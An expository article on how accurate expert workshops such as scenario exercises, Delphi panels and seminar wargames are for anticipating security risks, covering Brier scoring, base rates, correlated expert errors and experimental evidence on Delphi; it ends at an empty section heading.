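# Reliability of Expert Workshops for Anticipating Technology-Driven Security Risks

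## What expert workshops are and how their accuracy is measured

An expert workshop is any organised procedure for collecting judgements about the future from a chosen group of experts. Governments, armed forces and research institutes hold them to get early warning of dangers that have left little or no record, such as a new kind of weapon or an attack on a system that did not exist ten years ago. The usual forecasting models are poorly suited to such dangers. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for policy teams from the UK's Government Office for Science, explains that most of these models extend past trends and assume that the system keeps working the same way, so they become less reliable the further ahead one looks and the more the world changes. Three common workshop formats are the scenario workshop, the Delphi panel and the seminar wargame.

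### Scenario workshops

In a scenario workshop, participants write several contrasting stories of how the future could unfold and draw lessons from them. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, trace the practice to the 1950s, when the French government, the US military and RAND, an American research institute with close military ties, began using it. The oil company Shell brought it into business in the 1970s.

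The Government Office for Science teaches a version of the workshop that takes four to five hours and needs at least eight to twelve people, preferably of mixed backgrounds. Participants start with a list of ten or more "critical uncertainties" from an earlier session, which are important forces whose direction is uncertain. They turn each one into a line between two opposite outcomes, such as high, steady productivity growth and low, fluctuating growth. They then sort the lines into two independent clusters and choose one main axis for each. Crossing the two axes gives four quarters, each representing a different future, generally ten to twenty years ahead.

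Every participant visits all four quarters of the grid and describes life there, including work, politics and relations between countries. The group then names each future, and the organisers warn against giving the most appealing name to the one you prefer. After discussing what was surprising, the group passes its results to whoever writes them up. For a project on reaching net-zero emissions, the office put economic growth and technical progress on one axis and social cohesion and trust in institutions on the other. This produced four versions of Britain in 2050, called Slow Lane Society, Self-Preservation Society, Metropolitan Society and Atomised Society. The method does not require anyone to state which of the four is most likely.

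### Delphi panels

Members of a Delphi panel answer questions anonymously over several rounds, without having to meet, and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey devised the procedure at RAND in the 1950s for a military problem. *The Delphi method*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, describes a version in which a facilitator recruits five to twenty experts with different specialities and sends them the questions. Each expert returns a forecast with reasons. The facilitator sends back summary statistics and an outline of the arguments, and may point out answers far from the middle. The experts then revise their forecasts. Two or three rounds are usually enough, and people drop out if the process goes on much longer. The facilitator then combines the last round's forecasts, normally giving every expert equal weight.

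Anonymity is meant to stop the most senior or loudest person from dominating the group, but it also makes the process slower. A meeting can produce an estimate in an afternoon, whereas the Government Office for Science suggests allowing three to six months for a Delphi exercise.

The office's own method, however, produces a ranked list of concerns. Twelve to sixteen experts each offer about ten ideas in reply to one broad question. In the next round they pick the ten most important from the pooled list, and in the last they rate the most popular items out of ten for importance, and sometimes for urgency. The Food Standards Agency, which regulates food safety in most of the UK, invited 300 people to a Delphi exercise on how the food system might change over ten years, and used the outcome to steer two years of research. The exercise may have been useful, but a ranking of concerns cannot turn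 out true or false in the way a forecast can.

### Seminar wargames

A seminar wargame, also called a tabletop exercise, is a facilitated discussion in which players take the roles of decision-makers in an unfolding crisis. RAND has run such exercises on crises over advanced AI. A sponsor first brings a problem to a design team, which turns it into an aim and a handful of objectives, writes the opening situation and tests the game with trial players.

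In a seminar game, officers, officials and subject experts sit in teams, each representing a government, an armed force or some other party. They read a briefing on the situation and their side's goals, decide what their side would do, and debate what would happen next. The facilitator then moves the scenario forward in time, often adding a piece of news, and the players must deal with the results of their earlier decisions. Analysts take notes and write a report. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) distinguishes a seminar game from a group discussion of a scenario because players must face the consequences of their decisions.

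The British ministry envisages an umpire who decides the consequences, mostly by professional judgement. The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, from NATO Allied Command Transformation, describes a seminar form with no formal umpiring, in which the players discuss the likely results among themselves. Either way, the outcome of a run (one playing of the game) depends heavily on who takes part. The ministry concedes that no two runs will ever be the same, even from an identical start.

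### Four different uses

Institutions use expert workshops to forecast, but also to train people, to build agreement, and to find possibilities that nobody had considered and see whether a policy would survive them. NATO Allied Command Transformation divides wargames into learning games, which give players practice at making decisions, and analytic games, which give the sponsor information. It also lists building consensus among the benefits of a game, and Chermack and colleagues cite research in which scenario work increased trust between participants.

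A single event often has to serve several of these purposes, which can make it less accurate. In a training game, the directors may script events in advance or make the opposing side follow a set course so that trainees learn the intended lesson. An official who later reports that "the adversary escalated" may be describing something the directors scripted. Agreement among participants isn't reliable evidence of accuracy either, because a group can converge just as easily on a wrong answer.

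### The defence that workshops "do not predict"

Many practitioners consider it a mistake to ask how often their workshops have been right. The UK Ministry of Defence states that wargames "are not predictive". NATO says the same, as does the *Wargaming Handbook* (2024) from CICDE, the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre. The Government Office for Science holds that scenarios are neither right nor wrong, and Chermack and colleagues recommend scenario planning as a way to manage uncertainty without trying to predict.

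A game can show that an outcome is plausible without showing that it is probable. If a policy fails in one of four imagined futures, it has a weakness worth knowing about, however likely that future is.

Practitioners do not stick to it. The British handbook describes two Russian captains who played out a naval war with Japan at the academy in St Petersburg in 1902–03. The report on their game concluded that the best way to beat the Russian squadrons was a surprise attack on ships at anchor, without a declaration of war. Japan did this at Port Arthur in February 1904. The handbook uses the case to show the potential of wargames as "predictive analytical tools", then states in the next sentence that wargames cannot predict the future. It also credits the Royal Navy's anti-submarine games of the Second World War with having predicted the U-boat wolfpack and the acoustic torpedo.

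These successes are impressive, but someone picked them out afterwards, and the handbook gives no count of games whose warnings did not come true. It quotes Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, as saying that officers at the Naval War College had played the war with Japan so often and in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. If enough people play enough versions, some version will match what happens. Playing many versions gets officers used to the possibilities, but it doesn't help them decide beforehand which version to believe.

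Wargame findings influence spending. The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a briefing for policymakers, describes news coverage of games about a war over Taiwan, which carried the message that the US Air Force must buy new bombers and fighters to win. Some members of Congress want games to be a standard part of budgeting. Senior officials often rely on lessons from games they once played in, and organisations have sometimes changed the rules to influence the result or leaked results that help their cause. The briefing also maintains that wargames do not predict, and that their value is in showing why players chose as they did. In Britain, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, asks in the Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) for insights about the future to inform planning and decisions.

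A ministry that spends on one danger has judged it more likely, or worse, than the dangers it does not spend on. If a workshop had no bearing on likelihood, it would give the ministry no reason to choose the danger it portrayed over any other that a clever group could imagine. At some point between the workshop and the budget, someone estimates how likely the danger is, usually without writing the estimate down. People still make this judgement when a workshop is labelled "not predictive", but the label makes it harder to check.

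### What must be on paper before anyone can score it

A forecast can be scored only if it gives an event, a date and a probability. The event must be defined clearly enough that even two people inclined to disagree would agree on whether it had happened. "Hostile states could disrupt the power grid" cannot be scored because it has no clearly defined event, date or probability, and "could" is true of almost anything. A version that could be scored is "There is a 15% chance that, by 31 December 2030, a national regulator will publicly attribute a power cut affecting at least 100,000 customers to a cyberattack." Forecasters call a question resolved once the date has passed and the answer is known.

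Most workshop output never takes a form that can be scored, so its accuracy can't be measured. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where in the mid-2000s a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios for the next twenty years. In one, the center linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many of the center's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a 2006 retreat they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. Companies now fly astronauts to orbit, but the study gives no probabilities for the three scenarios, so nobody can say how right the team was or how wrong the leaders were.

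### Calibration, base rates and the Brier score

One of the two things to check in probability forecasts is calibration, which weather forecasters call reliability. It is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time. Testing it almost always takes many forecasts, because a single event that was given a 20% chance and then happened doesn't prove the forecast wrong. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950) sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast was below 20%, and half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wet spells from dry ones, but their high probabilities were much too high.

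Calibration alone is too easy to achieve, because a forecaster can get it by always giving the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen in general. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

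| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

Confidence pays when it is right and costs a great deal when it is wrong. (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his own figures run from 0 to 2, double the modern ones.)

The squaring also gives forecasters a reason to report honestly. Suppose the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore cannot expect to improve their scores by raising a number to sound the alarm or lowering it to look sober. Brier wanted this property because he had seen forecasters tailor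 their forecasts to earlier scoring systems.

### Why every forecast needs a simple rival

An accuracy score means little by itself. The classic example is an experiment in tornado forecasting that John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published in 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

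Finley's warnings were much better than chance. Tornadoes struck on 51 of those occasions and he had warned of 28 of them, whereas the same number of warnings issued at random would have caught about two. His percentage measured the wrong thing, because it came mostly from quiet days that anybody could have predicted.

People who verify forecasts usually compare them with a reference forecast. The online guide of the World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* defines skill as accuracy relative to that reference, which is usually either "no change" from the latest observation or the long-run average. In an example from Brier's paper, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the original doubled scale, where lower is better. It rained in three of the ten cases, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. The forecaster's error was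 therefore 55% lower than that of the constant forecast (1 − 0.19/0.42 = 0.55).

Comparing forecasts with a simple baseline matters even more for security risks because the events are rare, and the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without skill, according to the WMO. Suppose a panel assesses a hundred independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of happening within the year, and gives every one of them 20%. Its expected score is about 0.046, far better than the 0.25 it would get by giving every danger 50%. Yet the panel has overstated every danger twentyfold, and a forecast of 1% for each would have an expected score of about 0.01. There is also a better than one in three chance that none of the hundred happens, in which case a forecast of "no change" gets a perfect score. Judging forecasts of rare events takes a great many resolved questions, and a typical workshop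 produces a few at best.

Experts can report honest probabilities and leave caution to the officials who act on them, even when a missed catastrophe would do far more harm than a false alarm. Some would argue that this difference in harm is a reason for a panel to lean towards alarm. The WMO accepts a version of this argument, saying that deliberate over-forecasting may be justified where a miss would be very harmful, as with fog at an airport, although squared-error scores will penalize it heavily. But officials can account for the harm when they decide what to do. A precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking at any probability above 1%, and an official can apply that rule only if the experts' probability is honest.

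Besides "no change" and the base rate, a workshop can be compared with asking the same experts separately, once, and averaging their answers. This takes less of the experts' time than a workshop, which can take hours or months.

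## What probability theory says about group forecasts and single game runs

Averaging several people's separate estimates works because their mistakes partly cancel, with one person guessing too high and another too low. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a 1924 experiment in which Gordon asked 200 people to rank ten items by weight. Individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true order, while the average of all 200 rankings had a correlation of 0.94.

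Mistakes cancel out only when people make different ones. If all 200 had wrongly believed that the largest item was the heaviest, the averaged ranking would have put it at the top too.

### How much error averaging removes

Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity, such as the number of years a terrorist group would need to build a particular weapon. Each expert's error has a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. Any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

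The variance of the panel's average is its typical error squared. To find it, add up the *n* individual variances of σ² and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ² between experts, then divide by *n*². The result simplifies to

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

Adding experts shrinks (1 − ρ)/*n* towards zero but leaves ρ unchanged. For twelve experts with independent errors, the variance of the average is σ²/12 and its typical error is 0.29σ. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 0.54σ² and the typical error is 0.74σ. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of σ.

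| Experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) show in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that *n* experts whose errors have a correlation of ρ provide as much information as *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent experts. At ρ = 0.5, twelve experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two. This limit would apply even to the 300 people whom the Food Standards Agency invited to its Delphi exercise.

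A panel cannot detect this problem from its own answers, because an error that everyone shares does not show up as disagreement. At ρ = 0.5, the twelve answers would typically scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of 0.71σ. An analyst who assumed independent errors would divide that by √12 and report a typical error of 0.20σ, less than a third of the true 0.74σ. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) works through a similar case of twelve evaluators with very similar training. Averaging cuts their random noise to 0.29 of one person's, but it reduces the biases that vary between evaluators only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent people would.

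Even so, averaging is never worse, in expected squared error, than picking one member at random, though it can be worse than relying on the best member. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) gives an example with two people whose errors have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. Their average has a variance of 1.25, so the better person does better alone. If their errors were uncorrelated, the average would have a variance of 0.75, which is better than either person alone. But the organisers can rely on the better person only if they know beforehand who that is.

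### Why experts on one panel make the same mistakes

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, quote an earlier list of causes of correlation between experts' judgements: experts in a field work from much the same data, have similar training and methods, read the same public reports and discuss their views with each other. A workshop often adds to all of these, because its organisers invite people from one professional circle, give them one briefing and put them in a room to talk. If the briefing overstates how far a rival's weapons programme has got, all the participants start with the same error.

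In their mathematical model, each judge forms an opinion by weighting the same pieces of information, with some random error. The judges' agreement depends mainly on how closely the pieces of information agree. When every item in a briefing points the same way, two experts who weight the items differently will still reach similar conclusions. Inviting people who disagree about which evidence matters is therefore not enough to produce different conclusions if all the evidence comes from one source.

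Broomell and Budescu also collect measured correlations between experts. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, forecasting how many pages it would sell in a year, had an average correlation of 0.60. Figures from economic modelling range from 0.82 to 0.96. These numbers cannot be used as ρ in the formula, because they are correlations between judgements and ρ is a correlation between errors. Two perfect forecasters, for example, would always agree but have no errors to correlate. Estimating ρ requires past forecasts with known outcomes, which a panel on a new danger usually lacks. The value of 0.5 used above is an illustration, and the real one could be higher or lower.

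The skill of the participants matters too. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) compares an easy task, judging the length of a paper strip, with a hard one, guessing the number of candies in a jar. The strip data were consistent with estimates that were right on average. The candy guesses were systematically off, so their average was off too. Forecasting the effects of an unused weapon seems more like the candy task.

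According to work by Hogarth that Broomell and Budescu summarise, a new member who lowers the average correlation within the group can improve its forecasts more than one with a better individual record. Delphi panels try to reduce shared mistakes by having experts exchange reasons anonymously. The formula cannot be used to determine whether this exchange corrects those mistakes or spreads them, so experiments are needed.

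### What a few runs of a game can show

In the working-group report *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), John Hanley compares a wargame to baseball and a single run of it to the game between the Yankees and the Astros on 18 October 2017. He argues that one run of a wargame can no more predict a war than one baseball game can predict the score of the next.

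Repeating a game reduces uncertainty about its outcomes, but slowly. Suppose organisers play a crisis game four times and nobody uses nuclear weapons. If nuclear use occurs in a proportion *p* of all possible runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in four is (1 − *p*)⁴. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.53. Nuclear use could therefore occur in up to 53% of runs, and four runs without it would still not be surprising by the usual 5% standard. By the same calculation, if all four runs end in nuclear use, the true proportion could be as low as 47%.

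| Runs in which the outcome never appeared | Highest proportion of runs in which it could still occur |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Rubel, then chair of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, writes in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that most wargames are played once. He describes a board game in which a small fleet badly damaged a larger one after a series of lucky dice rolls with odds of roughly three in ten thousand. An analyst with a thousand runs could recognise this as a freak result, but a single run offers nothing to compare it with. Seminar games without dice have the same problem, since a tired or persuasive player can change the course of a run.

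Comparing versions of a game takes even more runs. Niblack and Kanter (1990) designed the RAND game in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* so that they could change key variables and replay it, a requirement they called untypical of political-military games. But suppose a crisis has a 50% chance of escalating under both versions of a rule. If the organisers play each version once, the results will differ half the time, and the rule change will seem to be the cause.

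Runs are also less independent than the calculation assumes. If the same facilitator uses the same briefing with players from the same ministry, the outcomes will tend to be similar, and the formula for experts applies to runs as well. With a correlation of 0.5, four runs provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Rubel saw a version of this problem in a large military organisation that pooled the findings of many games and gave more weight to those that came up more often. Sponsors tended to invite the same senior people each time, so an expert with a favourite idea could repeat it at every game and make it look well established.

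### From the game to the world

Treating a wargame as a forecast involves two inferences, first from the runs that took place to what the game usually produces, and then from that to what would happen in the world. More runs improve only the first inference. A thousand runs could establish that players escalate 60% of the time in a certain scenario, but the figure for real governments could still be 5%.

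Rubel gives several reasons to expect a gap. Players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders because no lives are at stake, no subordinate protests a dangerous order, and the game ends before they have to live with the results. Umpires also steer games. In a freely assessed game, where they decide outcomes without fixed rules, they may work backwards from the situation they need for the next move. Rubel therefore does not accept such games as evidence of who would win.

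Rubel's example is the Naval War College's Global game of 2000. The scenario put the American side on the brink of war, where it had to decide quickly to avoid very heavy casualties. Under pressure from the game's directors, the small group of experts playing the national leadership approved actions quickly and aggressively. The American players struck first and won decisively, and the post-game assessment attributed the victory to the speed that computer networks had given them. Rubel, who watched the game, thought this conclusion was invalid because the leadership had behaved so unrealistically. Playing the game again with the same instructions would probably have produced the same victory.

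Rubel still thinks games teach a great deal. He calls the knowledge they produce "indicative", meaning that a game can show what is possible and how one thing might lead to another. People must then judge how far it applies. Some findings need hardly any such judgement. In a homeland security game, for example, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help in a disaster, which is true whether or not the imagined disaster ever happens.

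Rubel advises against drawing conclusions from how often an event occurs across several games. If a type of ship sinks in two games, one may have tested the ship's defences, while in the other the umpires may have sunk it to see how headquarters handled the report. Analysts can still combine the problems each game exposes, such as confused command arrangements in one and a shortage of certain weapons in another, into a picture of what could go wrong.

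In *Wargames & the Scientific Method* (2017), the US Air Force officer Eric Murphy thinks Rubel is too strict. Social scientists test theories on case studies that differ in time, place and culture, and psychologists learn from artificial experiments, so he sees no reason to exclude games as evidence for or against a hypothesis. A single result would not prove or disprove the hypothesis, but it could add to the evidence.

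Murphy is right in principle, and probability theory shows what his argument requires. Suppose that players would escalate in 80% of runs if a theory of deterrence were true and in 40% if it were false. One escalating run then doubles the odds in favour of the theory, and four in a row multiply them by sixteen. But if players are so aggressive that they escalate in 80% of runs whether or not the theory is true, the odds don't change. So the value of the evidence depends on whether the thing being tested affects the game's outcome, and in most of Rubel's examples something else did.

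### Surprises that nobody would have listed

The economist Thomas Schelling defended crisis games in a 1964 debate inside RAND, which A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) describes. In a 1987 essay quoted by Conversable Economist (2020), he gave a reason for playing them that doesn't depend on frequencies. However rigorous or imaginative people are, he wrote, they cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to" them. He granted that games also motivate people and let them try out policies they would not want to propose seriously. He thought ordinary analysis could, in principle, match any insight from those advantages, but could not overcome the limit on what one person can think of.

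An opponent can find what the first player has overlooked, because the opponent has different aims and a reason to look for it. A computer simulation is less help. *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming* points out that a simulation can model escalation only with responses that someone entered beforehand, whereas human teams can devise new ones.

Shared training harms a game as much as it harms an average of forecasts, because it limits the attacks that the people playing the opponent can imagine. Suppose each of twelve participants has a 10% chance of thinking of a particular form of attack. If they think independently, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 72%. If they all think alike, the chance stays at 10%. When the people playing a foreign adversary went to the same staff college as everyone else, the surprise attacks they come up with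 are likely to be ones that the college teaches.

Planners also have to take seriously the surprises that a game raises. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese fleet staff rehearsed its plan in a wargame. Rubel recounts that someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were raiding the island. The planners seem to have ignored the question because the plan relied on surprise and they had no time to start again. They did not even order more searches in the area where such a force might be waiting, and American carriers did ambush the Japanese carriers in the battle.

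### Why rare events are hard for every method

Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, ask whether any method can give well-calibrated probabilities for rare events with large effects. Low probability is not the difficulty in itself. The chance that a given set of numbers will win the UK lottery was one in 13,983,816, and anyone could calculate it exactly. The trouble comes from six causes, several of which can affect a whole panel at once:

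- There may be few or no similar past events from which to work out a base rate.
- The past events may come from a world that has since changed, or may include no extreme cases.
- Forecasters may choose the wrong statistical model. Under the usual assumption about share prices, the crash of October 1987 should not have happened in billions of lifetimes of the universe.
- They may mistake a correlation for a cause.
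- Psychological biases distort their judgement. People give too much weight to vivid or recent events, ignore base rates, and fail to move far enough from a starting figure. In one study, more than 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chances of success at 70% or better, although as few as 33% of new businesses survived.
- They may look at the problem from only one angle and miss whatever lies outside it, which Goodwin and Wright call frame blindness.

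Experience corrects such errors only where forecasters find out how they did. American weather forecasters get prompt, detailed feedback, and for some kinds of weather their judgement was more accurate than the statistical models of the time. Life insurance underwriters may wait decades to learn whether they misjudged a customer, and in one study they did little better than lay people. Experts on unprecedented attacks are worse off than the underwriters because the event they are judging may never have happened.

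Goodwin and Wright compare eight approaches, including statistical models, expert judgement, Delphi panels, prediction markets and scenario planning, and find weaknesses in all of them. Delphi panels can in principle expose a bad assumption when members exchange reasons, but most panels exchange only numbers. Scenario workshops encourage people to think about causes, but participants may write their existing worries into the stories.

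Goodwin and Wright describe a scenario exercise that one of them ran for a large European bank's mortgage business a few months before the American sub-prime crisis, in which risky home loans failed on a huge scale. The directors chose ageing borrowers with interest-only loans and the future of mortgage brokers as their main uncertainties. They showed no awareness of what could cause the crisis, and the bank was considering lending more in the sub-prime market. All the participants came from inside the bank, and Goodwin and Wright say nobody can know whether outsiders with contrary opinions would have raised the danger. This is a single case, which they chose to report because it failed, but it shows that the method does not reliably bring up a danger even when it is close.

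A panel can estimate the probability of a very rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common steps, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying. There may be data on the steps even when there is none on the event itself. But the method covers only chains that somebody has thought of, and shared bias compounds with each step. If a panel overstates the probability of each of five steps by 50%, it overstates the final probability more than sevenfold.

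Goodwin and Wright recommend two responses. Organisations can try to widen their thinking, for instance by appointing critics to attack each scenario or by working backwards from an extreme result to how it could come about. They can also protect themselves against events they fail to foresee, with spare capacity, insurance and investments that are easy to reverse. This protection does not require forecasting the particular event, which is an advantage when forecasts are poor. But it costs money, and Goodwin and Wright found nothing in the literature on whether preparing for every possible crisis is worth the cost, or on how managers should rank the crises.

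## Experiments on Delphi panels

In one of RAND's first Delphi studies, finished in 1951, seven experts estimated how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American munitions production. Nobody could check their estimates. RAND kept the work secret for ten years, and the public version, Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), is abridged.

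The seven experts on RAND's early Delphi panel were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, a news account of RAND's early years. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. By the last round the range had narrowed to 167 to 360, so the highest answer was about twice the lowest instead of a hundred times. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes RAND's later version of the procedure, which used four questionnaires. The organisers invited anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend it or reconsider.

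The Soviet Union never attacked, so nobody knows whether the panel's final estimates of 167 to 360 bombs were right. The expert who first estimated 5,000 may have been the closest of the seven.

### Panels that agree on a wrong answer

Dalkey acknowledges in *Delphi* that researchers could measure accuracy only on questions whose answers they could check. On those questions, the median (the middle answer) usually moved towards the truth between rounds. For the rest, the researchers could report only that the answers had converged.

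Some panels have converged on a wrong answer. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) describes a panel that Helmer ran on the 1952 presidential election. After four rounds, its seven members had agreed that Adlai Stevenson would win, but Dwight Eisenhower did.

People's estimates can also converge when they know nothing about what they are estimating. A fixed point of light in a dark room seems to drift. In a 1936 experiment that Sackman describes, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif had people estimate how far the light moved, first alone and then in groups of two or three where they heard each other's estimates. The estimates began far apart, but by the fourth session each group had settled around its own figure, although the light had not moved. Delphi panels also tend to stop converging after three or four rounds, and Sackman suspects the same cause.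 The comparison is a little unfair to Delphi, because economists who study munitions plants know something about bombing them. But Sherif's result means that a panel's answers would converge in much the same way whether or not its members knew anything.

### How Delphi compares with simpler methods

To test whether extra rounds make answers more accurate, researchers need questions whose answers they know or soon will. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews the published experiments of this kind. Delphi panels were more accurate than the average of people who had never interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, such as the nominal group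 technique, in which people write down their ideas alone before discussing them. *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a blog summary of the review, adds that Rowe and Wright found 27 studies and asked the original researchers to comment on the review's coding of each one.

Delphi's lead over averages is probably real, but its lead over discussion groups could easily be luck. If each study that produced a winner were a coin toss, Delphi would beat averages in at least 12 of 14 studies about once in 150 tries, and discussion groups in at least five of six about once in nine. Counting wins also gives a small study the same weight as a large one and leaves out how much better the winner was. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, written to accompany the review, warns that there are few validation studies and that they often fail to describe the relevant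 conditions.

Dalkey's *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (1969) gives an idea of the size of the gain. In 1968 he and his RAND colleagues paid groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate almanac figures, such as the number of telephones in use in Africa in 1965. Between rounds the students saw the group's median and its quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.

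Dalkey's main tally covers 220 questions. In the second round, the median answer moved closer to the truth on 89 of them (40%), stayed the same on 80 and moved further away on 51 (23%). All eleven groups had at least as many gains as losses, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but Dalkey found the improvement "not particularly impressive".

Face-to-face discussion did slightly worse than questionnaires in his experiments. He split ten graduate students into two groups of five, which alternated between discussing questions and answering them by questionnaire. The questionnaire answers were closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion answers on seven, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another test, 23 people answered alone, then saw the group's median and quartiles, and then talked in groups of two or three. The feedback improved eight medians and worsened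 four, while the discussion improved nine and worsened eight.

The most lopsided result came from a doctoral study by Campbell, which Dalkey cites in support of Delphi. Graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups free to work as they liked were more accurate on two. Sackman dismisses the comparison as a straw man. The rival groups had no leader, spent a fixed time on each index whether or not they had finished, and had to give their estimates openly for the record. The indices were also partly related, so they were not 16 separate tests. Campbell never checked whether extending the trend would have done as well as either kind of group, although the figures were available.

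However, face-to-face groups did substantially better than Delphi groups in a 1970 study by Farquhar, reported by Sackman, on the estimation of a complex software project. One possible explanation is that each member of a software team knows a different part of the job and talking lets them combine that knowledge quickly, whereas students estimating the number of telephones in Africa have little knowledge to combine.

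### What students and almanacs leave untested

Dalkey chose almanac questions because he could check the answers and because the students, like experts giving an opinion, did not know the answer but knew related things from which they could work towards one. RAND's experiments with short-range predictions seemed to him to show much the same pattern of spread, convergence and accuracy, though he wanted better-controlled tests to confirm it. Sackman objects that settled facts about the past and complex future events share only the "trivial property" that anybody can have an opinion about them.

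Sackman's objection is serious for security forecasts. When Dalkey's students guessed the number of telephones in Africa, there was already a correct answer, and scraps of evidence about it were scattered among them. If nobody has yet built a weapon, much of the evidence about how an enemy would use it doesn't exist, so a panel can't uncover it by exchanging opinions. The horizons also differ, since Campbell's students were forecasting only the next few quarters. Students have nothing at stake in a telephone count, whereas an official on a security panel may run a programme that would gain funding from the forecast. Security panels also often have to put a probability on a rare event, which neither Dalkey's students nor Campbell's had to do.

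Dalkey tested whether people's answers improve with practice. In one experiment, students learned the true answer after each question and could see how they and the group had done. Over twenty questions, their individual first answers improved a little, but the group's median didn't.

### Who changes their answer between rounds

People whose first answers were further from the median were more likely to change them, and changed them by more. Dalkey calls those who changed their answers "swingers" and those who didn't "holdouts". The holdouts were mostly close to the median already, and were more accurate in the first round than the group as a whole.

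Much of the improvement can be explained by panel members who know less moving towards the group average while those who know more keep their estimates, even though nobody is told who knows more. Suppose the true figure is 100, and half the panel says 100 while the other half says 200. The average is 150, an error of 50. If the second half moves halfway towards the average, to 175, and the first half keeps its estimate, the new average is 137.5 and the error falls to 37.5.

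If the stubborn half is wrong, the same movement makes the panel less accurate. With a true figure of 200, the error rises from 50 to 62.5. Delphi therefore depends on people being more willing to change their minds when they know less. That seems a reasonable assumption for almanac questions, where students can tell whether they know anything about telephones. The link may be weaker for a new danger, since the person who won't change their mind may have better evidence or may just have defended the same position for years. Sackman reports that in Campbell's study, the correlation between forecasters' confidence and their accuracy did not differ significantly from zero. Confidence isn't quite the same as stubbornness, but the two are similar enough to make this result worrying.

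Part of the improvement remains unexplained. If everyone moved to the median, the median would not change, so some people must cross it. Dalkey found that students who started at the same distance from the median moved further if they were also far from the truth. He describes a strong pull towards the median and a weak pull towards the true answer. He suggests that on a second look people use information they had not used the first time, though he could not say how.

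### Medians and reasons

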